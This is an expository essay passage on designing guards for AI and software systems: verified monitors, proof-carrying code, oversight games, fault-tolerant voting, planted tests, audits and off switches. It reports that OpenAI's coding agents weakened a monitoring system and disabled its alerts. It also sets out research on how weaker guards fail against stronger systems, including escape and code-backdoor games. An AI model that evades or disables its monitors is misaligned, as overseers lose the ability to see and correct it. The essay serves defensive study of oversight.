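The nearest software equivalent of an intervenor is a guard that somebody has proved correct. *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Joshua Schneider and Dmitriy Traytel, 2019) gives such a proof for a monitor that checks a stream of time-stamped events against rules about who did what and when, such as "every payment needs a confirmation within an hour". The paper also compares the monitor's output with that of other monitors on randomly generated inputs, and reports several errors in faster, unverified tools written by monitoring specialists. *VeriMon*, by Basin, Dardinier and colleagues,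 describes the development of a monitor verified with Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

Testing can't give the same assurance, as Anderson observed. Kang and Kim (2026) explain in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that this is because safety is a claim about every possible input, and only a proof can cover them all.

Rice's theorem rules out a program that could inspect any guard and certify it, and *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) draws the same conclusion for guards that inspect programs before they run. Builders therefore have to design each guard to be easy to prove correct, which in practice means keeping it small.

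A proof also leaves several things unproved, including whether the rule is right. A verified guard could perfectly enforce the email assistant's cap of $500 per recipient per day and still let the assistant pay $500 to each of 20 fraudulent accounts, losing the user $10,000.

The guard's inputs may also be wrong. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) describes a gate that decides which requests reach an application. The gate runs on seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, and a verified program of 1,264 lines extracts the details of each request. But the component that authenticates users is unverified, and a bug in it could cause the gate to apply its policy correctly to the wrong person.

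Errors can also arise between the proof and the running machine. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes VeriPhy, a set of tools meant to prevent these errors in machines such as robots. Engineers first prove that a mathematical model of the machine is safe. VeriPhy then turns the model into machine code for an enforcer, with a proof for each stage of the translation. The enforcer checks every action of an unverified controller and corrects it if necessary. The model may still be wrong, but the enforcer also flags when the machine's behaviour departs from it, which can warn people that the proof may no longer apply.

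Finally, the program that checks the proof could be faulty. *Provably safe systems* (2023) answers that such a checker can be just a few hundred lines of code written by people. People can read a program that short line by line, so it is a reasonable place to end the regress, provided that they have also read the rule.

### Does a guard have to be as capable as the system it guards?

The Etzionis thought that a guardian could be less intelligent than the system it oversees, as long as that system couldn't outwit or short-circuit it. They compared it to a household circuit breaker, which is far simpler than the wiring and appliances but very reliable. The comparison holds for some guards. A breaker only has to respond to the current, so a smarter appliance can't draw too much without tripping it. Likewise, a guard that adds 90 and 20 and checks the total against a limit of 100 gets the same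 result however capable the assistant is.

A small game shows why extra intelligence sometimes doesn't help. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a count, and the first to say "21" wins. A player who stops on 1, 6, 11 and 16 will win whatever the other does. Once a program has learned this, a more intelligent opponent can't find a better strategy. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models write programs to play this game, and found that greater general ability stopped helping once models had discovered the best strategy.

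Weak guards can also check difficult work if the guarded system has to supply evidence. Finding two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 do. Checking a mathematical proof is likewise usually much easier than finding it. In 1997, the computer scientist George Necula used this idea in proof-carrying code. The supplier of a program attaches a proof that it obeys the recipient's safety rules, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. *Provably safe systems* proposes letting a powerful AI find such proofs. People would have to understand the rules and the checker, but not the AI or its proof.

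*Certified Control* (2021) applies a similar idea to self-driving cars. The main controller must submit each proposed action with a certificate containing evidence that the action is safe. A small guard checks the certificate instead of interpreting the road. The sensors authenticate their data so that the controller can't alter the readings before they reach the guard. For the assistant, a certificate might be an invoice with the plumber's digital signature. The guard would check the signature, the amount and the account number, then allow the payment. These checks would require no knowledge of plumbing, but they couldn't show whether the plumber had done the work.

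*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) extends this approach to AI systems in general. It calls for a model of the world, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that gives a quantitative guarantee, which may be a proof or a limit on the probability of harm. The verifier can then let through only what meets the guarantee. The world model is the hard part because it has to cover every future effect that bears on safety. A payment cap needs little more than a running total, but the model for a rule against harming people would have to include, for example, how they respond to an email.

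A gatekeeper of this kind also rejects some safe actions. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no fixed verifier can certify all safe behaviour once that behaviour becomes complex enough. It recommends attaching a proof to each action, which makes individual actions easier to check. But the guard still has to refuse a safe action if nobody can supply the proof.

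When a guard has to use judgement, a gap in ability matters much more. Engels and colleagues tested this with four games in which one model acts as a guard and another tries to defeat it. They took each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two models. They then gave each model separate ratings for how well it played each side of each game. If the guard's rating in a game is G and its opponent's is H, the guard's chance of winning is

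p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A guard with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, while one that is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. General ability doesn't translate directly into skill at a particular game, so the researchers fitted trend lines to the results. From these lines they estimated how often guards would succeed against a system 400 points ahead in general ability:

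| Game | The guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out in discussion which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two more capable debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a flaw that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

The debate result looks best, but a judge would be right 50% of the time by tossing a coin. The estimates already assume the best number of intermediate guards, and they fall further as the gap widens.

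These figures are a serious warning about learned guards, but they don't predict how often real guards will fail. The researchers instructed the models to behave deceptively, and a third model decided whether the AI in the role-played story had escaped. Escaping in a role-played story is also much easier than escaping in reality. None of the games gave the guard an exact rule to enforce, so the results don't count against guards that have one, such as circuit breakers and payment caps.

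Some researchers hope to bridge a large gap in ability with a chain of guards. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which people then trust to oversee a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues treat the chain as successful only if every link holds. Suppose that a guard has a 200-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, that the final system is 500 points more capable than the first guard, and that each point of general ability is worth one point in the game. The formula then gives these results:

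| Links in the chain | Chance that each link holds | Chance that all hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 55% | 16% |

Adding one intermediate guard helps a little here, but adding a second makes things worse. The calculated gains were much larger in other cases, mostly in games that favour the guard. When the opponent had the advantage at equal ability, a single link was best. The calculation treats the links as independent, though a mistake early in the chain could easily affect later links.

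Even a small chance of failure adds up if people use the chain repeatedly. If it fails 1% of the time and one failure means permanent loss of control, there is about a 50% chance of losing control within 69 uses.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some language models could produce harmful results that no efficient filter outside the model can reliably detect. It also questions whether a stronger guard would solve the problem. If a guard is as powerful as the system it guards, its owners need a way to ensure that the guard behaves as they intend. If they have one, they could give the work to the guard and stop using the untrusted system. This argument is strongest when the guard and the system do the same kind of work, since a company might reasonably trust a model to judge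 payments without trusting it to run the business.

### Guards that check one another

The Etzionis compared their guardians to markets and politics, where actors with conflicting interests limit one another and laws discourage them from colluding. Hurwicz's version has three guards. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. This arrangement needs no fourth guard if being watched is enough to keep each guard honest.

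In software, such a circle can identify a faulty guard if at most one is faulty and a working guard always notices a fault in the one it watches. Suppose guard 2 reports guard 1, and guard 3, which watches guard 2, reports nothing. If guard 2 were faulty, guard 3 would have reported it, so guard 2's report must be true. Somebody still has to collect the reports and act on them.

Guards can all judge the same action and vote on it instead of watching one another. If up to f guards may be faulty, they need 2f + 1 guards in total for the vote to be reliable, so that the working guards outnumber the faulty ones. With three guards, for example, two correct votes to block a payment beat one faulty vote to allow it. No guard watches the vote counter, but it can be simple enough to verify.

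Agreement is harder without a trusted central counter. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease analysed this case in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). Suppose three guards on separate computers must either all stop their parts of a system or all keep them running. Guard A receives the instruction and passes it to B and C, which then compare the messages they received. A faulty guard may send conflicting messages to the other two.

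If B receives "stop" from A, but C reports that A sent "continue", B can't tell whether A or C is faulty. If C is faulty, B should follow A. But if A is faulty and sent conflicting messages, C has received "continue" from A and a report of "stop" from B. If both follow A, B stops and C continues.

A fourth guard, D, solves the problem. B, C and D tell one another what A said, and each follows the majority. If A is faulty, the other three work properly and share the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. If one of the others is faulty, each working guard has A's true message and a matching report from the other working guard, which outvote the false report. In general, agreement by unsigned messages needs 3f + 1 guards:

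| Faulty guards to survive | Guards needed with a trusted vote | Guards needed with unsigned messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 |

Digital signatures reduce the number of guards needed, because a faulty guard can't forge a message from A. If B and C hold conflicting signed messages from A, both know that A is at fault.

These thresholds assume that every working guard gives the right answer. This is realistic for a payment cap, but less so for deciding whether an email contains personal data. The thresholds also assume that only a limited number of guards fail, whether or not the failures are related. Guards with the same blind spots can fail together and exceed that limit, so dividing power among them adds little protection.

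### Limited powers and protected settings

An easier way to make a guard safe is to give it less power. If it can only veto actions, it can't email a customer list or send money, even if it develops a fault or an attacker takes it over. A guard with its own access to the user's bank account could send money in either case. Hurwicz gives the example of an even narrower physical guard, a device in some car parks that slashes the tyres of cars leaving by the wrong exit. It can't be bribed, but it would also slash the tyres of an ambulance leaving that way.

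A guard with a veto can still miss things it should block, and a veto is safe only where waiting is acceptable. A veto can also carry more power than it seems to. A guard that rejects every plumber's invoice except one has in effect chosen the plumber, so somebody should check what a guard blocks as well as what it allows.

The guarded system must also have no control over the guard's settings. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure in October 2026 that its agents had weakened an internal monitoring system and turned off some of its alerts during two coding tasks. Anderson's demand for a tamper-proof guard therefore has to cover the files that configure the guard, including the list of alerts and the address that receives them.

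*OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's remedy, which includes a reviewer to block changes that would disable monitoring. The company also requires a safety case for every category of work, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Both measures seem sensible, but the reviewer is another guard, so it needs protection too. Where possible, it would be simpler to give agents no permission to change monitoring settings.

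Settings can also be made easier to tighten than to loosen. The assistant's user might lower the payment cap from $500 to $200 with one tap, but need to enter a password and wait a day to raise it again. Raising the cap is harder because a mistaken increase could empty the account, which is worse than the inconvenience of a mistaken reduction.

### Tests with planted faults

A broken guard may look the same as a guard with nothing to report. Testers can tell them apart by planting a violation and checking whether the guard reports it. Hurwicz gives a human example in which members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share further up. Higher judicial officials then set up a sting operation that led to arrests. The officials hadn't been elected, but the sting helped their careers and protected them from blame, so they didn't need unusual virtue to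 carry it out.

The program that runs such tests can be much simpler than the guard, because it is given the right answer in advance. To test the assistant's guard, the program could propose a $501 payment to an account that the user controls. If the guard allows the payment, the money is safe and the user learns that something is wrong. The testing program might also stop working, but a basic watchdog can detect that.

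Frequent tests reduce how long a broken guard goes unnoticed. If a guard fails silently once every 1,000 days on average and testers check it every 30 days, a failure will typically go unnoticed for about 15 days, so the guard is broken about 1.5% of the time. Daily tests would reduce this to about 0.05%. These figures assume that the test always detects the fault and that somebody repairs it at once.

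OpenAI has tested its own monitor with planted violations. In March 2026, Ellis reported that the monitor had examined tens of millions of coding sessions over five months. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none of the highest severity. The alerts from tests are good evidence that the monitor was working. But outsiders can't estimate its miss rate, even for planted violations, without knowing how many the testers planted.

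A company that counts every planted fault when testing a guard, including faults that don't work, gives the guard credit for the tester's mistakes. In Engels and colleagues' coding game, the guard won if it found the hidden flaw or if the flaw didn't work. More capable models won more often when planting flaws, but mainly because more of their flaws worked. The working flaws were no harder to find. Engels and colleagues add that many of the flaws would have been obvious to a person and that real attacks can be much more complex. A guard that passes such tests may still miss something the testers didn't think of.

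### Outside audits and published code

Caleb Watney, a technology policy analyst, suggested publishing the guards' code. He argued in R Street Institute's *Experts* that in some sense "everyone watches the watcher" if a guard's inputs and functions are public.

Publishing a guard's code allows more people to find faults, but it doesn't ensure that anyone looks. The Heartbleed bug let attackers read private data from the memory of web servers. It sat in OpenSSL, a widely used security program with public code, for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014. Publication also works better for written rules than for learned guards, whose code reveals little about how they will judge an email. Outsiders would need to test the trained model itself and have evidence that the company was running the version it had published.

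In *To Keep AI Safe — Use AI*, the Etzionis suggested that an AI auditor could reassure the public about Google's search algorithm without direct human involvement, which would protect Google's trade secrets. But the public would then have to trust the auditor instead of the algorithm, so the auditor would need some check of its own. For example, outsiders could test a published auditor on algorithms with known faults before Google let it examine the secret one.

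Human auditors can look for problems that software misses, including incentives inside a company. But their work depends on access and on who decides whether an audit is necessary. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use some automated hiring tools to publish a summary of an independent bias audit from the past year. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The other 373 may not have broken the law, because employers have considerable discretion over whether it applies to their tools. A law requiring audits of software guards could fail in the same way if companies decided which programs it covered.

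An audit also covers a particular version of a guard over a limited period. If a company changes the guard's settings the next day, the auditor's report is out of date. Planted tests and audits therefore complement each other, because automated tests can run every day and an auditor can examine whether they test the right things.

### The human off switch

Etzioni told the R Street Institute that "the best we can hope for" is an easily found off switch on every smart device, giving people control over operational programs and their guardians. A switch ends the regress because the person who holds it doesn't need permission from another guard. But someone has to notice the problem, reach the switch in time and be willing to use it, and people are poor at supervising automated systems. Knight Capital's faulty trading system lost more than $10 million a minute, so even a short delay in deciding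 to stop it would have been expensive.

People may also use a guard's off switch to keep a system running without protection, as Uber did with its test car's factory braking system. One solution is to make turning off the guard also stop the system. For example, the user of an assistant that makes payments could still stop it at any time, but couldn't leave it making payments with the guard off. If the system has to keep running, turning off the guard could hand control to a backup instead.

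The Etzionis aren't consistent about who should have the final say over AI systems. *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* gives it to the people who build and use the systems, because they are responsible for them. *To Keep AI Safe — Use AI* gives it to "the people subject to software". These groups overlap for the email assistant. But in their imagined loan program, the bank uses the software and the applicants are subject to it. The bank has little reason to switch off a profitable program that treats some applicants unfairly.

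Hurwicz's voters are a better model for this case. They can end a chain of guards because bad enforcement harms them and they can remove the officials responsible. They don't have to be unusually honest or watch every official all the time. A politician who has seen voters remove a corrupt predecessor has a selfish reason to behave. Rejected loan applicants can't vote out a bank's software, but they can sue the bank, complain to a regulator or press elected officials for stricter rules. These remedies are slower than an off switch and depend on applicants finding out that the program treated them unfairly.
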